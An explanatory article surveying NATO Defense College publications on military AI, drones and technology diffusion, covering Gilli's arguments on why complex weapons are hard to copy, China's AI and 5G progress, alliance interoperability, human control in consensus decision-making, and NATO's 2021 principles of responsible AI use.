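# NATO Defense College research on AI, autonomy and strategy

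## What is the NATO Defense College, and what does it publish on AI?

The NATO Defense College is a school in Rome for senior military officers, officials and diplomats from the 32 countries of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and from partner countries. Its small Research Division publishes papers on security. Since 2019, a few have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), drones and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

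General Dwight D. Eisenhower, NATO's first Supreme Allied Commander Europe, proposed the College to train people for key posts in the new Alliance. The first course opened in Paris on 19 November 1951, according to the College's *History*. In 1966 France withdrew from NATO's integrated military structure and the College moved to Rome. The College's *NDC@70* (2021) page dates the move to 1967, so it may have continued into that year.

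Most of the NATO Defense College's work is still teaching. Its main programme is the Senior Course, and the 149th opened on 31 August 2026, according to the College's *News* page. Shorter courses serve generals, admirals and ambassadors, and a Regional Cooperation Course brings in partner countries from the Mediterranean and the Middle East. Much of the teaching concerns how an alliance reaches decisions. In June 2026, for example, the members of Senior Course 148 spent a week simulating a NATO crisis. In a message in the College's *The NDC proudly celebrates its 75th anniversary* (2026), NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte called the College the place to train "military and civilian officials to become future NATO leaders".

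The College takes its strategic guidance from the North Atlantic Council, in which every member government has a seat, and the Military Committee, which brings together the members' chiefs of defence. According to the mission statement in Fundit's *NATO Defense College (NDC)*, the College prepares selected officers and officials for NATO appointments and fosters "strategic-level thinking on political and military matters". The College is part of NATO, but many of the people who write for it come from outside the organisation.

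### The Research Division and its authors

The College set up an Academic Research Branch in 2004 to expand its research. Florence Gaub, who directs the present Research Division, says its task is to do strategic-level research that looks two to five years ahead, widens the options open to NATO's decision-makers and tests new ideas. Gaub (2024) adds that the researchers also lecture and help to write the curriculum, and that their work is meant as much for the College's own students as for leaders across the Alliance. This helps explain why the papers are short, assume a reader who knows the military but may know little about the technology, and usually end in advice. By Gaub's description, a 2019 paper on AI would have looked no further ahead than 2024.

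The Division is small. The NATO Defense College's *Researchers* page lists a director, a deputy, four senior researchers and 20 "Senior Non-Resident Associate Fellows", who are experts with jobs elsewhere. None of the 26 lists artificial intelligence as an area of expertise. Two fellows list "technology", two others list "emerging technologies", and one senior researcher lists "cyber" and "big data". Russia, deterrence and the Indo-Pacific are much better covered.

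Gaub draws up the annual research plan and budget and manages the fellowships, according to the NATO Defense College's *The Head of the Research Division* page. The Division chooses fellows for their profiles and expertise, and since March 2025 it has brought them to Rome once a year. At the first of these meetings, the College's dean said it wanted a community and a network of knowledge as well as authors, according to NATO Defense College (2025). The College does depend on the fellows as authors, since they wrote or co-wrote five of the nine papers in its main series between January and early September 2026. Other outside authors wrote the remaining four, and none of the nine came from the Division's six staff.

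One of the fellows, Andrea Gilli, is the most important author in the College's work on AI. He wrote or edited the Division's first AI papers while he was a senior researcher there, and his College publications on military technology from that period date from 2019 to 2022. He studies technology and military strategy, and is best known for arguing that advanced military power is hard to copy. He still writes for the College occasionally, and in 2025 he and Mauro Gilli published a paper there on climate change and anti-submarine warfare.

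### Formats, series and whose views they carry

Until early 2023 the College published mainly short Policy Briefs and longer Research Papers, which often collected chapters by several writers. It also published a Russian Studies series, which the fellow Andrew Monaghan edits. The Outlook replaced the Policy Brief as the standard short paper in October 2023. The Insight followed in 2024, with a looser format that has included scenarios, handbooks and fiction.

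The Division also sorts its papers by theme into four series, which the NATO Defense College defines on its *Publications-old* page. The War Series covers the course of present and possible future conflicts, including how and where the parties fight. The Strategy Series covers the concepts, doctrines and frameworks that leaders use to deal with a larger problem. The Future Series covers developments that matter to NATO outside any particular war, and the Hindsight Series reviews earlier predictions for lessons that today's forecasters can use. None of the series is specifically for technology, so papers on AI appear in whichever one suits them. The College has also sorted its older Policy Briefs and Research Papers into these series.

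A College paper gives its author's views. Its recommendations are not NATO policy, which needs the agreement of all the member governments. NATO staff do sometimes see drafts. Ben Connable, whose paper on forecasting is discussed below, thanks the head of net assessment at NATO headquarters for reviewing one. Such a review probably makes a paper better informed, but it doesn't make it an official position. NATO's official position on AI is in the strategies it adopted in 2021 and 2024.

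The NATO Defense College Foundation, also in Rome, is separate from the College. Populer's *NATO Defense College Foundation* describes it as a non-profit, non-governmental think tank that dates from 2011 and grew out of an idea shared by its president, Alessandro Minuto-Rizzo, and the College's leadership. The Foundation's *10 Years The Report* (2022) sets out its own programme, with strands on the Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa, and "game changers", and calls its relationship with the College a partnership.

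The two are particularly easy to confuse on AI, because the Foundation has a very similar name and has published a paper on the subject, which someone could easily cite as the College's. Berger wrote the paper, *The Alliance in the loop*, as a junior fellow of the Foundation after NATO's 2021 Brussels summit. It surveys military uses of AI and urges NATO to find out what each ally does best and coordinate on that basis, so that allies do not pay twice for the same thing. It relies on the College's work for its list of priorities and draws its definition of AI partly from a talk Gilli gave at a Foundation conference in 2020.

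### The technology papers, 2019 to 2026

The table lists the main titles on technology and related later papers on forecasting and China. The College's own catalogue needs care because one list, *The Future Series*, includes *The Brain and the Processor* twice, once correctly as a Research Paper and once as a Policy Brief with a different number.

| Date | Title | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* | Policy Brief |
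| 2019 | *Imitation, innovation, disruption* | Policy Brief 25 |
| December 2019 | *The Brain and the Processor* | Research Paper 6 |
| July 2020 | *NATO and 5G* | Policy Brief 13 |
| November 2021 | *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* | Russian Studies 5 |
| October 2022 | *Drone warfare: an evolution in military affairs* | Policy Brief 17 |
| 2024 | *Float like a butterfly, sting like a bee* (how allies adapt to drones) | Outlook 03-2024 |
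| 2024 | *Controlling the danger* (AI-enabled nuclear systems) | Outlook 07-2024 |
| 2025 | *How China sees the future and what it means for NATO* | Outlook 05-2025 |
| April 2025 | *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* | Outlook 06-2025 |
| June 2025 | *Two to tango* (Russian-Iranian drone cooperation) | Outlook 08-2025 |
| August 2025 | *What foresight does NATO need?* | Outlook 09-2025 |
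| June 2026 | *Mind the minds* (China's education strategy) | Outlook 06-2026 |
| July 2026 | *Betting on blue* (forecasting for arms purchases) | Outlook 07-2026 |

The table begins with the papers on how NATO itself should adopt AI. *NATO-mation* and *The Brain and the Processor* both date from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. The College then published papers on Russian views of AI, on drones as the war in Ukraine made them impossible to ignore, and in 2024 on the narrower problem of AI in nuclear systems.

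Between October 2023 and 7 September 2026, the College issued 31 Outlooks and seven numbered Insights. Three of those 38 titles mention AI or drones. Two are the drone papers of 2024 and 2025, and the third is the 2024 nuclear paper, the only one with AI in its title. No title contains the word "autonomy" or "autonomous". By contrast, 11 titles mention Russia or Moscow, and 13 contain the word "future", "foresight", "forecasting" or "scenario".

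Titles are only a rough guide to what the College's papers cover. *Tactical datalinks* (2026), for example, is about the links over which forces exchange data, which autonomous systems may depend on, but its title doesn't mention autonomy. The College also publishes fewer papers than it did, with at least 25 Policy Briefs in 2019 and 20 in 2022 but ten Outlooks in 2025, so there is less room for any subject. And other parts of NATO work on AI, so a short list of College papers doesn't show how interested the Alliance is. Even so, the gap between AI and the College's main subjects is too wide to be explained by the wording of titles. Since 2023 the College has published on AI occasionally and on Russia and the study of the future regularly, and its staff list fits that pattern.

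### Foresight and forecasting

The College's papers deal with both forecasting and strategic foresight. Forecasters estimate how likely something is, while people doing strategic foresight work out several possible futures and check whether today's plans would hold up in each. Gaub told an Australian podcast, summarised in The Strategist's *Stop the World* (2025), that foresight aims to stretch decision-makers' imagination so that they can act on risks early. She emphasises "weak signals", small early signs of a change that most people have not yet noticed.

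The College has done a good deal of work on foresight. Its Insights include two sets of "Dragon King" scenarios (the term refers to extreme events that give some warning), a handbook on foresight methods, and a science-fiction anthology, *NATO 2099*, with an accompanying graphic novel. Another publication, *The North Star*, is dated February 2031 and credits its photographs to ChatGPT. In October 2025 the College hosted the Allied Foresight Conference with Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, that develops the Alliance's future forces. The programme in NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) included a keynote on "preposterous futures" and a classified session on getting from foresight analysis to the future force.

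It is harder to say whether all this activity improves decisions, a problem addressed in one of the College's own papers. Sarah Bressan, a research fellow at the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, held a fellowship at the College from October 2024 to January 2025. *What foresight does NATO need?* (Bressan, 2025) examines whether NATO's foresight practices are up to the task and what other organisations could learn from them, according to GPPi's introduction of the same title (GPPi, 2025). In the published summary, Bressan advises NATO to invest in understanding where foresight has succeeded and how those successes fed into decisions, and then to spread the practices that work. If NATO still has to find out which of its exercises influenced a decision, it has been producing scenarios without a good way of judging them. Bressan also wants NATO to consider a wider range of futures,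 including "fringe futures", because they challenge assumptions and help analysts pick up weak signals.

*Betting on blue* (Connable, 2026) criticizes the evidence NATO uses to forecast future war when it decides what equipment to buy. According to the paper's summary, sound purchasing needs a forecasting method grounded in real-world data, and the present baseline for land warfare is inadequate. NATO may therefore be buying equipment that is not the best answer even to the threat from Russia. Connable, who runs the non-profit Battle Research Group, proposes basing forecasts on records of many past cases, and he uses a new Ground Combat Database to show what sort of findings such records can yield. He argues that better data and methods are already available.

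The NATO Defense College's *The Hindsight Series* page lists an Outlook from the year before on a related question, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti. Forecasting a technology differs from forecasting a war, because a forecaster may predict fairly well what a sensor or a missile will be able to do in 20 years and still be wrong about how armies will fight with it. A ministry that relies on the forecast can then buy the wrong equipment.

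A third paper, *Heed the warning* (Ikani, September 2026), deals with intelligence warning, where there is much less time. Ikani objects to the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures, because often only some links in the warning chain break while the others work well.

Connable's method is less useful for AI because it relies on a database of past battles. Tanks and artillery fought in hundreds of those battles, but autonomous weapons have a short combat record, mostly from one or two recent wars. For these weapons, planners have to rely on arguments like those Gilli made in 2019, about how new military technology spreads and who gains from it.

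## Will AI let rivals such as China overtake NATO?

In *Preparing for "NATO-mation"*, Gilli (2019) argues that AI probably will not let rivals overtake NATO, and certainly not soon. He is responding to the fear that AI, machine learning and big data will quickly shift wealth and military strength from today's leading countries to others. He accepts that new technology has sometimes done this, but thinks it usually takes a long time. He also rejects the fear that algorithms will turn crises into wars.

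### The economic argument

Gilli argues that a technology shifts economic power quickly only if it rapidly changes how countries create wealth and only some countries can adopt it. Most technologies are too slow. The steam engine took about 100 years to have its full effect. Computers came into use in the early 1950s but did not noticeably affect productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. Both took this long because they required other inventions, infrastructure and changes in how people worked. If AI follows the same course, its economic effects will be enormous, but countries will have decades to adjust.

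Gilli gives the fuel engine and electricity as examples of technologies with massive and immediate effects. But he thinks such technologies also become available very quickly, so there is little risk of being left behind. He warns that a country that invests heavily in one may end up subsidising its rivals. If a country still falls behind, he blames its culture, or armed forces that fail to understand the change.

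The inference from "works fast" to "spreads everywhere" is weak because some fast technologies reward whoever arrives first. A NATO (2020) article on fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) describes telecommunications as a market in which early entrants take enormous value and leave little room for competitors. It also recounts that the United States moved in May 2020 to restrict the supply of semiconductors to Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and that Huawei confirmed its survival was at stake. If one country can deny another the parts it needs, a technology can be both fast and exclusive, which Gilli thought unlikely.

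### The military argument

Gilli argues that two common fears about AI contradict each other. One is that it will let any country catch up with the strongest armed forces, and the other is that it will let one country pull ahead of everyone else. If AI is a general-purpose technology that anyone can easily use in battle, competitors will soon copy or counter each new use of it, so nobody will have a lasting advantage. If it is hard to use in battle, it will spread slowly and NATO will have time to prepare.

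NATO starts ahead, so if nobody can keep an advantage, it loses the one it has. Even a short-lived advantage can matter a great deal if a rival starts a war while it lasts.

Gilli expects AI to be hard to use. His example is the French navy, which tried in the mid-nineteenth century to offset Britain's superiority with new technology. Steam engines freed its ships from the wind but had limited endurance. Iron hulls could not stay afloat once a shell hit them, and explosive shells had a shorter range than solid shot. These technologies took almost a century to transform naval warfare.

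A small mistake in automatic path-control software can send a submarine below its maximum depth, and an enemy can feed the software false data. Commercial products are especially vulnerable because they weren't designed for combat. Gilli adds that good equipment does not win battles without tactical and operational skill, so competent armed forces will introduce intelligent machines only as fast as they can solve these problems.

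### Complements: the example of drones

When a technology makes a task cheaper, people do more of it and need more of the goods and services that go with it, which economists call complements. Gilli's example is the drone. Drones made live video from far away much easier to get, so armed forces wanted more of it, and they needed more bandwidth to carry it and more trained analysts to watch it. The aircraft may be cheap and easy to build, but the supply of bandwidth and analysts limits how many drones a force can use.

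Staffing and bandwidth can tightly limit drone operations. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists four aircraft, 14 pilots and a video crew of 30 for a 24-hour patrol. On those figures, a force with 90 video staff can watch only three areas around the clock, however many drones it buys. A single Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, needs 500 megabits per second of bandwidth, according to *China's Drone Air Power* (2022). That is five times what the entire US military is thought to have used in the Gulf War of 1991.

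Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, a researcher at ETH Zürich, had made a similar argument in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which questions the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. In an extract, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they conclude that drones are unlikely to redistribute military power, because many countries cannot afford or run the supporting systems. This argument fits large drones that depend on satellites and ground stations much better than small ones, which a soldier can fly by watching the camera feed, without a team of analysts. The College returned to the subject in a 2022 brief that calls drone warfare "an evolution in military affairs".

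Gilli expects AI to run into the same kind of shortage, and a worse one the more disruptive it proves. But AI can also relieve the shortage of analysts that drones created, because software that recognises objects in video does part of their work. AI then needs complements of its own, such as computer chips, reliable data and people who can check the results.

### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

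Much of Gilli's confidence comes from *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), a longer study of how countries copy weapons. Gilli and Gilli dispute the "advantage of backwardness", Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers gain by borrowing what others paid to discover. They agree that this worked for weapons in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but argue that weapons have since become so complex that copying them is no longer a cheap way to catch up.

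A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Any part may interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

To copy such a machine, a country first needs the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience to use someone else's design. The Gillis call this absorptive capacity. Civilian industry once supplied most of it. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business during the First World War. Modern weapons often need tools that no civilian company has. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

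The other obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. Stolen blueprints do not contain it, and even its owner can lose it. When the United States needed more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, few records of the process remained and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. A defector cannot bring much of this knowledge because each engineer knows only a small part of a project such as the F-35, which more than 6,000 engineers worked on.

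The Gillis test the theory on two rising powers. Imperial Germany set out to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and China set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

| | Germany and the *Dreadnought* | China and the F-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Original enters service | 1906 | 2005 |
| Copier's experience | Just over a decade of warship production | Fighters based on Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s |
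| Military spending | Doubled, 1890–1916 | Rose about tenfold, 1991–2017 |
| Access to foreign know-how | Limited, and the navy made little use of it | Some 50 terabytes of stolen data, a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft, Russian and Israeli help |
| Result | Rough parity within three to five years | The J-20 entered service in 2017, with weaker engines and stealth |

Germany succeeded even though its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, resisted bigger and costlier ships and held back research on turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, against 2.45 percent of British ones. China had far more help and money, so if copying were easy, it should have succeeded too. Yet it spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015 and was still struggling in 2019. The Gillis also note that when the US Air Force asked in 2017 what it would cost to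 restart production of its own F-22, which had stopped only six years earlier, the answer was $10 billion.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, brought this argument to the College's readers and applied it to AI, quantum computing and 3D printing. They say there is real reason to worry that such technologies offer rivals a cheap way around NATO's industrial lead, but that rivals face harder problems than NATO does, especially with ships and aircraft that must survive against a capable enemy. They advise NATO to target its defence investments better, draw on each ally's industrial strengths, and experiment with new technologies so that its forces can adopt them later.

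### Objections to the theory

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the longer study in the journal *International Security*, and the Gillis replied, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had taken a different view in earlier work that the Gillis quote, warning that as the military draws more on the commercial sector, its technology could become "lootable" and armed forces could quickly reverse engineer each other's systems. His warning matters more for AI than for fighter jets, because private companies develop most of the leading AI models.

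The Chinese case is also weaker than it first looks. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to service, so the Gillis conclude that copying saved China almost no time. But China began with a much weaker aircraft industry, so matching the American pace was an achievement. The J-20's differences from the F-22 are evidence that copying failed only if China wanted a copy. Little is publicly known about the J-20's sensors, so the Gillis infer that the sensors are weak from reported problems with its flight-control software. They put the saving per aircraft at 14 to 20 percent, but their estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22 imply 16 to 30 percent.

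Their strongest evidence, the engines, may now be out of date. According to National Security Journal, a commentary site, the J-20 has new WS-15 engines and can credibly "supercruise", or fly faster than sound without afterburners. The site still rates the F-35 higher in a one-on-one fight. *Characteristics and Challenges of China's Absorptive Strategy in the Technology Race*, an article in a Hungarian journal, finds that absorbing foreign technology has brought China closer to the United States, but that China cannot take the lead without more original innovation.

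A rival can also counter an aircraft without copying it. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, says stealth has given the United States an advantage for more than four decades and that China has tried to both copy and counter it. In Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), the analyst Ecklebe says the new sensors that Chinese writers are counting on are unproven or limited. Ecklebe still considers China's air defences formidable, because China has joined its radars and missiles into a single system. The Gillis regard integration as one of the hardest parts of modern weapons production, and China seems to be good at it in air defence.

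The Gillis expected autonomy to make weapons more complex and therefore harder to copy, but they left open whether new production methods would change this. They also wrote that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition in design. That premise is much weaker in 2026, when AI systems do original research in mathematics.

### The College's papers on 5G and China

Chinese companies did overtake Western ones in 5G. In *NATO and 5G*, Gilli (2020) writes that the new networks could add trillions of dollars to the world economy and support many other technologies, including AI. They still need large investments, and they raise questions about technical standards, military uses, cybersecurity and the role of Chinese companies. In the brief's opening, Gilli gives the general advice that NATO should draw strategic lessons from all of these issues.

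The NATO article on 5G attributes China's lead to experience from a failed attempt to enter the 3G market, heavy public investment, low costs and an enormous home market. Because 5G depends more on software, the company that integrates the equipment gets deeper access to the data. The article suggests modular networks, in which open interfaces let allies combine equipment from several makers and avoid depending on one.

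Allies disagreed widely about the danger. In 2020 only the United States had taken effective steps to keep Chinese companies out, while Hungary and Spain had already adopted Chinese equipment. Germany passed a stricter security law, but Huawei's share of Deutsche Telekom's 5G network then rose to well above 60 percent, according to the German Marshall Fund (2022). The fund adds that the mobile traffic of nearly all NATO troops in Germany passes through Chinese technology at some point.

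The Gillis' theory is about weapons, so 5G does not refute it. Telecommunications companies agree on common standards and sell to civilians, so they write down much more of what they know. AI models are closer to 5G than to stealth fighters in this respect. Researchers publish many of their methods, and a trained model is a file. Whoever has the file has the working product, while someone with the blueprints for an F-22 would still have to build the plane. The know-how for training the next model, however, is harder to take.

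The later Outlook *How China sees the future and what it means for NATO* (Politi, 2025) finds that unification with Taiwan is central to the "Great Rejuvenation" China plans to complete by 2049, but that Chinese forces are still too limited to intervene there in the short term. China's military expansion may pose a growing challenge to NATO, but slower economic growth and an unfavourable population trend make its long-term ambitions doubtful. The summary does not recommend a policy.

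*Mind the minds* (Strina, 2026) is about education, which supplies one of Gilli's complements, skilled people. According to the paper's summary, China is becoming an education superpower at unprecedented speed, which strengthens its science and technology. Weaknesses in its schools and society, and growing mistrust abroad, may slow it down. Strina wants NATO to think about China beyond the military domain and to use its own education and training institutions to teach critical thinking. This advice is sensible, though the college that published it has an interest in promoting education, and it would do little about a shortage of engineers.

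### The 2019 brief in 2026

Gilli wrote in 2019 that if Russia wanted to move money from nuclear weapons and submarines into "unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective technologies" such as AI, NATO should probably encourage it. Seven years later, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, an AI-enabled system called Maven, made by the American company Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026). The system reportedly ran Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic (The Next Web, June 2026).

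So military AI is no longer unproven in the sense Gilli meant, though it may still be unreliable. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026). A count of targets also does not show how many were correct or what the strikes achieved.

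The Iran war supports the argument about complements. The United States could strike so many targets because it had aircraft, missiles and intelligence as well as the software. A country with only the software would have had a long list of targets but no means to strike them. If the press reports about Minab are right, the complements missing there were current intelligence and people who acted on warnings.

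The short lag of Chinese AI models is a bigger problem for Gilli's reassuring conclusion. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest public American ones by only some months, whereas the J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22. When Amazon released an American alternative, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI (December 2026). The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is probably somewhat longer. Even so, AI models seem to be the kind of technology that spreads fast and gives nobody a lasting advantage. Gilli allowed for this possibility, but it means NATO cannot rely on better models to stay ahead.

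Better organisation might still keep NATO ahead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This is close to Gilli's point about steam engines and computers. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, likewise expects NATO's competitive edge to come from integrating AI purposefully across its digital systems. But Kapoor and colleagues are writing about society in general, and armed forces at war have stronger reasons to hurry than most companies.

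Gilli's premise about complements therefore holds up best, and the Gillis' theory still holds reasonably well for aircraft and submarines. The theory does not apply to AI models, and the century that navies took to master steam is a poor guide to how long NATO has. In 2019 Gilli urged the Alliance to start addressing infrastructure and the shortage of talent, and *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020) expanded on this advice. With Chinese models only months behind, the advice is more urgent than the rest of the 2019 brief suggests.

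## How should NATO adopt AI and keep people in charge of it?

NATO's members are unlikely to follow Gilli's advice at the same pace, and allies with very different technology may be unable to fight together. *Will artificial intelligence challenge NATO interoperability?* (Dufour, 2018) raised this problem at the College before Gilli's first brief on AI. Dufour credits much of NATO's success to its cohesion, which depends on sharing the burden and on interoperability, the ability of allies' forces and systems to work together. Interoperability was already getting harder in 2018, and Dufour expected new technologies to make it harder still over the next two decades. Dufour expected AI to have the greatest effect because it multiplies the effects of the other technologies and makes advanced autonomous systems possible.

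### How uneven adoption could divide allies

The simplest cause is a difference in speed. Suppose one ally's software spots an enemy vehicle in drone video within seconds, but the nearest gun belongs to an ally whose staff still check every report by hand. The faster force can wait and lose much of its advantage, or fight without the slower one. If it keeps fighting alone, the few countries with the best software will do most of the work, and burden sharing will suffer too.

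Allies that have all adopted AI can still have trouble working together. In a scenario from Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, two allies each build a model to analyse images. They train the models on different pictures, labelled by different rules, and send intelligence reports to the same NATO commander. If the reports conflict, the commander has no clear basis for choosing between them. A common file format wouldn't help, since both reports could follow it and still disagree. The commander would need to know how each country trained and tested its model, which a government may not want to reveal.

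NATO still needs common standards. European forces have fragmented command systems that cannot easily share data, according to *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). But ECFR warns that whoever defines the standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Allies don't need identical software. In *NATO Targets AI Interoperability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Matheny notes that companies develop software in many different ways and still get systems that work together. The European Union (EU) is also developing its own rules for defence AI, with more emphasis on technological independence. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* says the greatest danger is that NATO and the EU will drift apart without anyone managing it.

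### People, machines and decision by consensus

The College's main publication on the challenges people face in working with these systems is *The Brain and the Processor* (Gilli, 2019), an edited collection. In the foreword, Antonio Missiroli, then NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges, expects AI and autonomy to change how NATO and its adversaries operate, but finds it unclear when or how. He cites Roy Amara's "law" that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. He also thinks these technologies could shift the balance of power between countries, a possibility Gilli had played down earlier that year. He thinks much will depend on who has access to the technology and whether they have clear ideas about how to use it, which raises questions about values and norms.

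Two NATO lawyers, Nadia Marsan and Steven Hill, wrote a chapter on international law and military AI. Hill, who headed NATO's Office of Legal Affairs until February 2020, built on their chapter in a 2020 essay, *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*. He found that NATO had no agreed policy on military AI and that discussions were still at an early stage. Allies generally accepted that existing international law applied to military AI, and several had adopted principles of their own. Hill doubted that the similar wording of these principles showed real agreement, because two countries might apply the same principle differently to a particular military use.

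Autonomous weapons received less attention at NATO than an outsider might expect. This may have been because diplomats were already discussing them in Geneva, but Hill thinks the more likely reason is that the technology suited more routine jobs. He says AI can search through surveillance data when there is too much for human analysts, and can defend computer networks by recognising patterns of attack and patching weaknesses early.

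Faster analysis could help NATO's governments agree, because it is hard to keep all of them up to date when a situation changes quickly, but it could also put pressure on them to act before they have agreed. The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus, and its ambassadors need time to consult their capitals. If software detects an attack and recommends a response that has to start within minutes, some allies may feel that the machine has in effect decided for them. Hill warns that they could see this as evading the Council's political control, or as escalation, and in an extreme case as inconsistent with NATO's defensive purpose. They might then come to oppose military AI just when NATO needs it to keep its advantage.

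Governments can avoid some of this by deciding earlier. The Council already approves rules of engagement before an operation so that commanders do not have to ask about each use of force. It could also approve rules in advance for automated responses to cyberattacks. Advance approval works less well for events nobody foresaw, and a government that approved a rule in peacetime may regret it in a crisis.

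Hill's other main worry is that allies on the two sides of the Atlantic had no common approach to who owns data, who may share it and on what terms. He sees a precedent in NATO's agreement on sharing battlefield evidence to prosecute foreign terrorist fighters, which took a lot of legal discussion. NATO expects each member to follow the laws that bind it, and does not require them all to follow one body of law. That makes agreement easier, but it also means that one ally's lawyers may forbid a use of data that another ally's lawyers allow.

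Keeping people formally in charge may not be enough, because an officer with the authority to overrule a system may lack the experience or time to tell when it is wrong. Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro (2021), in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, think AI is unlikely to make decisions for the Council any time soon. They are more concerned about the lower ranks, because digital systems tend to draw decisions towards the top of a large organisation, so junior staff take less responsibility and gradually lose practice in making decisions. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, likewise warns that people risk losing skills as they delegate more tasks to machines, and that shorter deadlines can impair their thinking.

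### The "NATO-Mation" study

In December 2020 the College published a much broader study, *NATO-Mation*, by Andrea Gilli with Mauro Gilli, Ann-Sophie Leonard and Zoe Stanley-Lockman. General André Lanata of the French Air Force, who then led Allied Command Transformation, wrote in its foreword that many of the study's proposals closely matched his command's own work.

Lanata argues that companies drive progress in AI and move far too fast for traditional defence procurement, so armed forces may receive software that is already obsolete. He concludes that the advantage will go to whoever adopts commercial technology quickly, which he thinks depends less on the technology than on changing NATO's organisation, culture and procedures. This is consistent with Gilli's 2019 argument about complements.

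The study proposes a "3S" strategy. Lanata does not list the three S's, but he considers his command's motto a concrete way to phrase the approach: "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up towards Full Scale Continuous Innovation". His own plans suggest what each part of the motto could involve:

- **Start small:** NATO would first buy commercial AI products that already work, to demonstrate their value and build momentum.
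- **Think big:** It would rethink its whole organisation, with speed as the main aim.
- **Scale up:** It would spread successful trials across NATO, with proper funding, skilled people and a shared base of data and computing.

The study calls for a place where innovators are "protected and nurtured". Lanata's command had set up an Innovation Branch with a software laboratory, which was testing whether AI could search public data for information on the risks in an area where NATO planned a mission. A protected laboratory can easily produce prototypes that nobody else adopts. Lanata's remedy was a partnership with NATO's communications agency to spread the laboratory's working methods, in which developers, security specialists and system operators work together from the start. He had also asked many times for more money for innovation, and had formed a group of experts to push NATO to base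 more of its work on data.

Lanata considers the human side essential and asks for "informed trust to the machine (not blind faith!)". A user with informed trust would know what a system does well and when it is likely to fail. Lanata also wants clear procedures that fit the human role to the kind of decision. An officer can safely leave document filing to software and check a sample later, but an attack needs much closer control.

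He is less patient with ethical debate, which he calls essential but says must not slow NATO's research or exploration of the technology. That is reasonable for early experiments, because it is hard to write good rules for uses nobody has tried. But developers choose training data and design controls long before a system enters service, and those choices affect how biased it is and whether its user can overrule it. Hill's essay also gives a practical reason to settle such questions early. Allies who are unsure of the rules may not trust each other enough to cooperate, so ethical and legal work can speed up adoption.

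### NATO's strategies of 2021 and 2024

NATO's defence ministers agreed its first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The public summary gives most prominence to six Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every type of AI application throughout its life. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that they are similar to the US Defense Department's principles. The table compares NATO's principles with the American and French ones that Hill listed in 2020.

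| NATO principle | What allies commit to | Closest national principle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies | France: respect for international law |
| Responsibility and Accountability | Use appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | US: responsible; France: responsibility of human command |
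| Explainability and Traceability | Make applications appropriately understandable and transparent, and review them | US: traceable |
| Reliability | Define each use and test for safety, security and robustness within it | US: reliable |
| Governability | Allow appropriate human-machine interaction, detect unintended consequences and be able to switch systems off | US: governable; France: sufficient human control |
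| Bias Mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | US: equitable |

The wording of NATO's six principles leaves a great deal to judgment. Three of them depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none requires a person to approve each attack. Hill's doubt about whether allies mean the same thing by the same words therefore applies to these principles too.

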